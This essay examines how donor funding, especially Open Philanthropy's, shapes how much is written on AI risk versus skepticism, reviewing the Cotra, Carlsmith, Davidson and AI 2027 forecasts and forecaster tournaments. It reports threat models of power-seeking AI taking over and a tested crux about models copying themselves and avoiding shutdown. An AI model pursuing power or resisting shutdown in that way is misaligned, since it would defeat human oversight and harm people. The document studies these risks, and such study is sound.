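Influence can also discourage people from writing in the first place. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that large teams of policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's research papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers who expected a paper to be blocked wondered why they should spend time on it. Here the pressure worked against warnings. Another of Transformer's sources, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the company demanded much less support for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.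 The introduction to a special journal issue on the AI industry, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

Funders can also select among people who worry about AI risk. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that power in the field began to shift in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to effective altruists. These effective altruists thought AI would advance more gradually and that making it safe was less hopeless. Open Philanthropy, whose leader Holden Karnofsky held this milder view, became the main grantmaker. It kept supporting MIRI, but it did not simply fund the people with the most alarming views.

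### Careers, reviewers and time

Most grants pay for training, fellowships, conferences and offices rather than particular texts, but this support makes it more likely that someone will write one. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this process in four places where the AI safety community forms its ideas: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. Donors support many of these steps, and each one makes the next easier to reach, though nobody in the story pays the student for an opinion.

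The study describes community-building and research as reinforcing each other, which is plausible. But it can't show how much less the community would write without donors, because it looks at only one community by design. Academics in many fields also have mentors, journals and friends who agree with them. A comparison with a field of similar size and little philanthropic money would better show the effect of donors.

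Training programs offer some evidence that a lack of funding limits output. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a program that matches new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. If a program turns away most applicants, more money should let more people do the work. However, some applicants may simply want to work on AI, as many people do.

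The field also supplies its members with readers. Many researchers post their work on LessWrong, a forum popular with the rationalist community that grew up around MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. They get detailed comments there within days. Joining the Alignment Forum requires earning "significant trust" from existing members, and working professionally on alignment isn't enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that Ahmed and colleagues also found the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. None of this excludes skeptics, but a skeptic is usually a stranger and so gets less of the free feedback that improves a rough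 argument.

This help also has a drawback for the worried side. Krueger says that researchers outside universities give three reasons for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write such papers, and they are too busy. As a result, much of their work is never reviewed by anyone who starts out unconvinced. Short deadlines make this worse. Fear of AI mostly increases the amount of writing, but at its strongest it can reduce it. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described a person who expects human-level AI within two years and feels that "we can't be standing around writing".

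Donors may also encourage organisations to publish by judging them on their publications. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on making transformative AI safe, partly to help potential donors do this. An organisation that expects donors to look at such a list has a reason to publish. The list includes works "motivated by" the challenge of making transformative AI safe, so an essay arguing that the challenge is imaginary would be unlikely to qualify.

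Funding also gives people time to answer objections. Dave's missionaries could have been volunteers, but the people whose rebuttals Emily heard were paid. When a skeptic publishes an objection, a paid opponent can spend a week on the reply, and the skeptic then needs another free weekend to respond. The skeptic often stops after two or three rounds, so a newcomer sees an objection that has already been answered.

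### A thousand readers

Funding can lead one side to write far more than the other. Suppose 1,000 able people read the best case for AI risk and 200 find it persuasive. One in ten of those 200 looks for a paid job in the field and half of them get one, so 10 people write full time. Of the 800 who were not persuaded, 2 care enough to write about it, each using a tenth of their working time, which adds up to 0.2 of a full-time writer. The worried side produces 50 times as much writing, although four in five readers rejected its argument.

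All these numbers are invented. To show which ones most affect the result, each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Worried side (full-time writers) | Skeptical side (full-time writers) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.2 | 50 to 1 |
| 500 readers persuaded | 25 | 0.125 | 200 to 1 |
| 10 readers persuaded | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 unpersuaded readers write, instead of 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 25 to 1 |
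| No paid posts, and all 20 who wanted one write a tenth of the time | 2 | 0.2 | 10 to 1 |
| A funder pays the 2 skeptics to write full time | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |

The quality of the argument matters less than one would expect. Even if only 10 readers in 1,000 found it convincing, the worried side would write twice as much as everyone else. Paid time matters a lot. Without any paid positions, the ratio would be 10 to 1, so in this example the motivation gap accounts for a factor of ten and salaries for another factor of five.

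The skeptical side is so small that the imbalance would be cheap to reduce. Paying two people $200,000 a year each, or $400,000 in total, would reduce it from 50 to 1 to 5 to 1, while finding two more amateurs would only halve it.

Everyone in the example says what they think, so the imbalance comes entirely from selection. Influence would matter if some of the paid writers changed their minds. Suppose two of the ten do. If they kept their salaries and published their doubts, there would be 8 writers on one side and 2.2 on the other, or about 4 to 1. If they lost their posts and wrote in their spare time like the other skeptics, the ratio would be 20 to 1. If they kept quiet and carried on as before, it would stay at 50 to 1. Because so few skeptics write, even a little self-censorship among funded authors could hide a large share of the opposing case.

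Some of the 800 will be professors, who have salaries whatever they conclude, and accounting for this would shrink the ratio in the example. The example also counts all writing equally, though one good rebuttal can answer many reports that rely on the same premise. Still, 50 to 1 is not absurd. If donors pay for the equivalent of 100 worried writers, that ratio would leave two skeptics, and titotal could think of only a tiny handful of people who made a living from skepticism.

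### Did the writing follow the money?

The best-known early texts on AI risk came before the large grants, and the idea is older still. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance came "nearer and nearer", as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom described his famous machine that turns everything into paperclips. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name and with modest gifts from a few donors, to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. According to Campos and Schiff, it began working against the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that such a machine might wipe people out. The donors had backed an institute for building the technology faster, so their money can hardly have caused that change of mind.

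Early writing about AI risk attracted money. When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, almost all AI safety work happened at MIRI and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The two spent $1.75 million between them that year, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), enough to pay about nine people $200,000 each. The early texts therefore had some financial support, and Bostrom had an institute to write in. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Open Philanthropy started its AI program in 2016. The Centre for Effective Altruism dates the field's growth from the book's publication.

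It is harder to establish whether the money then produced more writing. Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, to $6.56 million, and by then more than 50 organisations had AI safety programs. But the Centre warned that spending had grown partly because several researchers had moved from nonprofits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where their pay was far higher.

The number of people working on AI safety later grew along with funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, while other staff, including those who work on policy, grew from 100 to 500. The number of researchers who list AI governance as a field on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300. Funding for governance had grown quickly in the preceding years, as one would expect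 if grants create authors. However, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also gave governments, journalists and students a reason to care about AI policy. Campos and Schiff say that this attention brought in new people and that Open Philanthropy expanded its policy grants in response to it, so public interest could have caused both increases.

Donors look less important for academic papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, which uses a broad definition, counts 31,270 articles between 2017 and 2022 and growth of 313% over the period. If all of the roughly half a billion dollars that donors had given by 2024 had gone to those articles, each would have received $16,000, about a month of a $200,000 salary. Universities and companies must have paid for most of them.

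Papers at the three main machine learning conferences support the same conclusion. An AI system that sorted the accepted papers by title and abstract identified 101 on AI safety in 2023 and 370 in 2024. Researchers wrote most of the 2024 papers in 2023 and early 2024, before the big increase in grants could have paid for much of the work. In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. These organisations published more every year, but their share of the papers fell.

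These counts cover few of the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, which mostly appear outside these conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the conferences since 2019, only 34 were about policy, governance, strategy or forecasting. Donors probably matter more for long reports than for technical papers, because a university will pay for a paper on how to interpret a neural network, but few employers outside the field want a 100-page report on how humanity might lose control of AI.

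Taste may also explain some of the imbalance. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that effective altruists and rationalists admire original research and "lone genius" contributions more than the ability to build organisations. People with these tastes would have written a lot on any subject, and a movement with the same fears and donors but less admiration for research might have produced fewer essays.

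The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 is the closest thing to an experiment. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community was "still going strong" afterwards, which suggests the writing did not depend on any one donor. But Open Philanthropy was still making grants, and ChatGPT came out the same month, so nobody saw what the field would do with less money and the same amount of attention.

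## What are the long reports that funders commissioned?

Many of the numbers people quote when they argue about AI risk come from four long reports. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote three of them. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) forecast when advanced AI would arrive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the chance of a catastrophe. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated how quickly AI would go from doing a fifth of mental work to doing all of it. The three researchers didn't need grants because Open Philanthropy paid them salaries to help it work out what to believe.

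The AI Futures Project wrote the fourth report, *AI 2027* (2025). The project is a nonprofit that chooses its own subjects and raises money from donors, so the report was commissioned only in a loose sense.

| Report | Who paid | Length | First headline | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Over 200 pages with appendices | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | 2040 |
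| Carlsmith, 2021 | Open Philanthropy | About 50 pages | 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 | Above 10% |
| Davidson, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Four parts | Three years from 20% to 100% of mental work | None for the three years |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and private donors | About 70 pages plus supplements | Superhuman AI around 2027 | Later, then earlier again |

### Cotra: when will it arrive?

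Cotra tried to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, her employer's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. She began by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system with the techniques of 2020. Because nobody knows this, she based several guesses on biology, including the amount of computation a human brain performs and the amount evolution needed to produce one, and weighted them by plausibility. According to Epoch AI's summary, she gave a 10% probability to every guess being far too low. She then projected how fast developers' computing power would grow as they spent more and chips became cheaper, and how much improved algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. In her model, transformative AI arrives when developers have enough computing power to train it.

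Cotra's report gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. She asked readers not to spread its charts widely, partly because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In August 2022 she moved her own even-odds date to 2040.

Even 2040 may be too late a forecast. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), compared her inputs with what happened. She had expected effective computing power, which counts both the hardware and the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander estimates that in her model, human-level AI needs roughly 12 factors of ten more effective computing power than the AI of 2020 had. That growth takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one, before allowing for any slowdown when companies run out of money.

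Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower and assumed about 30%, whereas the later estimate for leading AI systems was 200%. She had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on this input. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge of forecasts whose dates were too late, but the growth figures come from Epoch AI's data.

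The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made one of the better early criticisms. He argued that the long calculation mostly repeated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. He also pointed out in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper, and this point turned out to matter more than his main objection. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he expected someone to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such approach has appeared and that progress has been smooth, as Cotra assumed, although Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late.

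Cotra gave 90% of the weight to guesses that enough computing power, used with techniques like those of 2020, would produce transformative AI. A skeptic who thinks today's methods lack an essential ingredient would not accept that weighting, and more accurate growth rates would not resolve the disagreement.

### Carlsmith: how likely is a catastrophe?

Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He split the argument that such systems could take over into six premises. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

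| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
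| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the result most. For the third premise, Carlsmith thought it might not be very hard to train away the tendency to seek power, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before a system's release. For the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas. A world that had just suffered that much damage would probably respond with recalls, laws and perhaps bans, as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. He expected less responsible companies to continue anyway, which is why he put the fourth premise at 65%.

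When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

A common objection to this kind of calculation is that long chains of premises lower the final probability. People hesitate to give any step 95%, so every added step lowers the total, and they forget that a world where the first three premises had come true would look much more dangerous than ours. Carlsmith tested this by compressing the argument into three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He conceded that the check was weak, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six being true, so his figure was a lower bound. A related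 objection is that he asked what has to go wrong for humanity to lose control. Asking what has to go right for humanity to stay in control for good tends to produce higher estimates of the danger.

In May 2022 Carlsmith announced in a short note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no reason. Greater confidence that such AI was coming can't explain the whole increase, because raising the first premise to 100% gives only 7.9%. He must also have changed his mind about the danger itself, or added scenarios that the six premises don't cover.

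### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy chose the outside reviewers and asked them for their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (December 2021) contains the comments of reviewers who agreed to publication, with his replies. Ten reviews came out at first and two more later.

Their estimates of a catastrophe by 2070 differed by a factor of millions. One philosopher gave 0.00002%, or one in five million, and an anonymous computer science professor gave about 0.001%. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave 0.4%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave 0.5%. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave 2%, and another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, gave 3.5%. Five gave estimates above Carlsmith's 5%: the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (9%), the philosopher Ben Levinstein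 (about 12%), the forecaster Eli Lifland (about 30%), Daniel Kokotajlo (65%) and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI (77% or more).

Open Philanthropy chose the report's reviewers itself, but it evidently did not pick only people who shared its view, since several of them thought the danger negligible. It also published reviews that said the report understated the danger. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report as clear and well-reasoned but called its 5% estimate "much too low". Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

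The reviews don't seem to explain the revision, however. Seven of the ten published before May 2022 gave a lower number than Carlsmith, and he then doubled his estimate. He may have been right to do so, because AI was improving quickly and new evidence matters much more than a reviewer's guess. He may also have given more weight to the views of people around him. He wrote in the report that the friends and colleagues he discussed these issues with most were "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about them. He included himself, since he had chosen to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. He tried to correct for this but said it was difficult.

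### Davidson: how fast will it go?

Davidson asked how long the transition would last, from when AI could readily automate 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of it. He assumed that the gap between these two points could be measured in effective computing power. He guessed that AI at the end would need 10,000 times as much as AI at the start, but thought that anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

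The rest of the calculation concerns speed:

- In the simplest version, companies add half a factor of ten every year, so the four factors of ten take eight years.
- A more careful model of investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthens this to about 12 years.
- Once AI helps to improve algorithms and chips, the estimate drops to about five years.
- Running the model many times with uncertain inputs gives a median of about three years, with a one in ten chance of less than ten months and a one in ten chance of more than 12 years.

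The short transition therefore depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development. Davidson also expected AI that can do all mental work to lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in less than a year. Because the model includes AI's effect on its own development and allows for more spending by companies, its median date for human-level AI was 2043, compared with 2053 when he used Cotra's framework with the same requirements.

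Davidson listed the model's weaknesses himself. It treats data as unimportant, ignores delays in putting AI to use, and assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020. Trent Kannegieter wrote the best outside criticism, which gave five arguments for longer timelines and was published with Davidson's encouragement. Events have so far favoured shorter timelines. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer data into the model in 2025, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

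Crox's check was less independent than it looks. Epoch AI supplied the corrected data, but it had also written the model's code and run Davidson's simulations, according to Epoch's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch also depends on Coefficient Giving for much of its money. A skeptic might reasonably want chip counts from another source, though nobody seems to have shown that Epoch's are biased.

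### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, and both went on to write *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The report is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. It has two endings, one in which companies and countries keep racing and one in which they slow down. The group told donors on Manifund that its method combined extrapolated trends, detailed spreadsheets, industry rumours, conversations with experts and tabletop exercises in which players act as presidents and chief executives. The group presented 2027 as roughly the single most likely year, not as a confident prediction.

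In September 2025, five months after publication, the group announced $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. By then the website had received about a million visitors and the team had run about 35 tabletop exercises. Donors could read the report before giving, so most of the money rewarded that work and paid for the next report. Nanda made a token donation and called the scenario "scarily plausible", although its events moved substantially faster than he expected.

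titotal, the skeptical blogger, wrote the most detailed criticism. In June 2025 he worked through the code behind the timeline and found that one of its main curves reached superhuman ability within a few years almost regardless of how capable one assumed today's AI to be. The shape of the curve was producing the date, and he saw no good reason for choosing that shape. Lifland accepted some of the points, and the group later replaced the model. The new version, released at the end of 2025, put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. In spring 2026 the authors moved their dates earlier again.

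Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the whole scenario. The group's second big publication, *AI 2040*, describes what the group would like to happen. According to the group's donation page on Every.org, this is a joint American and Chinese effort to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Like most policy writing in the field, *AI 2040* assumes the danger is real.

### Were the reports written to support a view already held?

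Open Philanthropy had decided that AI mattered years before it published any of these reports. Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) says that his view on the importance of AI risk had changed "fairly dramatically" over several years. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was highly confident that it was at least 1%. He considered this essential for giving the cause as much priority as he planned to. His evidence was mostly conversations that he couldn't publish. His main technical advisers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and an unrepresentative sample of researchers. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic.

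Karnofsky was also fairly confident that "a maximally thorough investigation" would put the chance at 10% or more. Cotra's report was the most thorough yet attempted, and it put the chance by 2036, the end of his 20-year period, somewhat above 10%.

This agreement is weak evidence that he was right, because the investigators were his employees and he had helped shape the question. Cotra used his definition of transformative AI, and he commented on drafts of Carlsmith's and Davidson's reports. Carlsmith thanks 22 people for input on his report, and seven of them, including Karnofsky, Cotra and Yudkowsky, also gave Davidson feedback. With so few people involved, a mistake they all shared could survive several rounds of careful criticism.

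Still, someone hired to frighten the public would have written different reports. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a 5% chance of catastrophe were modest by the standards of the people Open Philanthropy was talking to, and Carlsmith spent much of his report on reasons why things might go well. By late 2022 Karnofsky was writing that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10%, as Carlsmith had a year earlier.

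Cotra's main mistake also made her forecast too reassuring. Some of the people most worried about AI accuse Open Philanthropy of a bias opposite to the one skeptics suspect. They say it preferred distant dates and small risks because those sounded respectable, and released Davidson's faster forecast only after ChatGPT had made short timelines acceptable. The timing doesn't support the second charge. Davidson's draft came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, but he had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and spent the following year adding features and answering feedback.

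Pressure from colleagues is still a concern, because the three estimates that changed after publication or from one report to the next all moved towards more danger. Cotra's date came forward ten years, Davidson's model gave a date ten years earlier than hers, and Carlsmith's probability doubled. Growth in computing power and better algorithms are good reasons for the earlier dates. Carlsmith's probability isn't based on any similar measurement. It depends on judgments about how hard AI is to control and how well governments would react, so pressure from colleagues would be hardest to detect there.

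There is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy selected people who already took the danger seriously, and little evidence that it pushed them towards higher estimates. The choice of questions may matter more than selection or pressure. The staff asked when AI would arrive, how likely it was to take over and how fast the change would be. Carlsmith's question allowed a reassuring answer, but nobody on the staff had the job of making the best case that the danger is negligible. When Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced the priority in 2016, Karnofsky saw "much room for debate" about it. Paying one employee to argue the other side at length would have been a natural way to have that debate.

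### What would a skeptical report have cost?

A similar research group's budget allows a rough estimate of what one long report would cost. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or roughly $317,000 per person including overheads. Open Philanthropy's long investigations usually took more than a year, and the expert review at the end was slow. Eighteen months of one person's time would cost about $475,000, and paying a dozen reviewers $5,000 each would bring the total to around $535,000.

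At that price, the $4.5 million that the AI Futures Project announced in 2025 would have paid for eight skeptical reports, each costing about 0.1% of what donors gave to AI safety that year. At the lower figure of $200,000 a year, a skeptic without an institution could produce one for about $360,000.

A skeptic could build on Carlsmith's report, which sets out its premises so that opponents can replace his numbers with their own. Keeping four of the numbers and lowering only the two 40% figures to 10% gives a risk of 0.3%, close to Garfinkel's estimate. The skeptic's report would need to defend the two lower numbers at length, by showing that building AI that doesn't seek power is easier than Carlsmith thought, and that people would stop a dangerous system long before it took over the world.

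Money alone would not have bought the comments that Carlsmith got from 22 people in his field. The skeptic would also need an employer afterwards. This work has been insecure even for people worried about AI risk. Forethought lists Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team and the Future of Humanity Institute among several groups that no longer exist. But those researchers had other jobs to go to in the same field, and a skeptic who spent 18 months arguing that the field's main worry is mistaken would probably have to look elsewhere.

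## Has the same money paid for skeptical conclusions?

The same money has paid for work with skeptical conclusions several times. Open Philanthropy has given about $17.5 million to a research institute whose best-known finding is that skilled forecasters think AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. In 2023, Open Philanthropy held an essay contest and gave the prizes to authors who were, on the whole, less worried than the judges. This is strong evidence against the idea that the money only buys agreement. But most of it paid for forecasts and data, and very little paid for a skeptic's time to write a long report.

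### A tournament of forecasters

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave numerical estimates of the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Over four stages, they explained their forecasts to one another and tried to change each other's minds. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so FRI paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

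The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, and those who best predicted the others' views gave lower estimates of every danger. Their accuracy may count in favour of the low estimates, or it may only mean that people with ordinary opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

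Neither figure is very reliable. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out before the end, so the 3% may overstate what experts in general believe. The superforecasters' lower figure could depend on how FRI asked the question. When it surveyed the public, people who answered in odds instead of percentages gave estimates about a million times lower. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, but the tournament didn't test how much the wording affected them.

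FRI also put the superforecasters' predictions about chip prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, which moved its date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Some of those predictions had already proved too cautious when FRI published the result. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four of them, about AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of these outcomes, an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long term.

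### What the funder did next

Schukraft (2023) writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament, though it had supported planning work by Tetlock in 2021. Its response to the results is more useful evidence of whether it funds skeptical conclusions.

In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy recommended grants to FRI totaling $6,305,675 over three years, according to its *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting*. FRI published its findings the following summer. Open Philanthropy then gave FRI a $75,000 prize because it considered the tournament "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records another $10,080,000 over three years, awarded in February 2025.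 The money was partly for research on how to forecast existential risks, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025).

A funder that punished low estimates would not have behaved like this. FRI had also published a finding more awkward for people worried about AI risk than a low estimate. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers think this fits people who look for confirmation of their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong.

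### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

Participants' views may not have moved in the tournament because many had barely encountered the arguments before and had to discuss them among a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with AI as the only subject and Open Philanthropy as the funder. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists suggested the worried experts.

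For eight weeks the participants read, forecast and argued, online and on video calls. They had to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, due by about 2030, would change their minds about the danger by 2100. FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried expert's went from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of them said the reason was the attention AI had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than the skeptics' arguments.

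Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The best crux the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. FRI calculated that knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. The skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived.

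The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried experts 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. They disagreed mainly about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping events. The skeptics' median answer was 2450, and the worried experts' was 2045.

The motivation gap implies that skeptics won't spend much time on a danger they don't believe in. But in this project the median skeptic spent 80 hours, while the median worried expert spent 31. If 80 hours was typical, the skeptics together did about 22 weeks of full-time work, which is more than most unpaid critics can manage. They did it because someone had organised the project and given them opponents, questions and a deadline.

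Several skeptics found their own estimates uncomfortably high, and one said that a 1% chance of most people dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance. Even a 0.12% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent, on average, to 9.6 million deaths. A donor could accept the skeptics' figure and keep making many of the same grants, so funding this kind of skepticism is not very threatening. Funding an argument that the risk is too small to justify any spending would test the donor's tolerance more.

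### The 2026 expert panel

FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey in which more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public regularly answer questions about AI. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the panel.

In the eighth round of questions from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), in spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI's definition requires the AI to outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. If AGI does arrive, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters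 no longer expect slower progress than experts, at least on this question. The next round, FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers dangers, including the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has already corrected its LEAP report once in response to a skeptic. FRI had asked panelists to predict how other panelists would judge AI's progress, then reported the answers as the experts' own probabilities. After titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, FRI revised the report and acknowledged the revision in a note on *Introducing LEAP*.

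### Skeptics and optimists with grants

Forecasters can give a low estimate of AI risk without writing an argument for it. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, is probably the clearest case of a long skeptical argument from inside the funded institutions. He wrote it at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good, which received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

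Thorstad disputes the step in the AI risk argument that relies on runaway self-improvement. He argues that good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, that one slow stage of research can hold up all the others, and that hardware will reach physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also tended to produce much slower gains in performance, for example at chess. He concludes that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote the leading philosophical defences of the idea, gave too little reason to expect such rapid self-improvement. Thorstad later got a job at Vanderbilt University, so writing against the donors' view did not end his academic career.

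AI Impacts, a small research group that has also received money from Open Philanthropy, has helped make the opposing case available. Its leader, Katja Grace, published a long essay in 2022 on the weaknesses of the basic argument for AI risk. The group also interviewed four researchers who thought AI would probably turn out safe without a special effort. One of them, Rohin Shah, summarised the interviews in his *Alignment Newsletter*. All four found the traditional arguments for AI risk fairly unconvincing. They expected AI to improve gradually, so that researchers would notice and fix problems, because nobody wants to build a machine that works against them.

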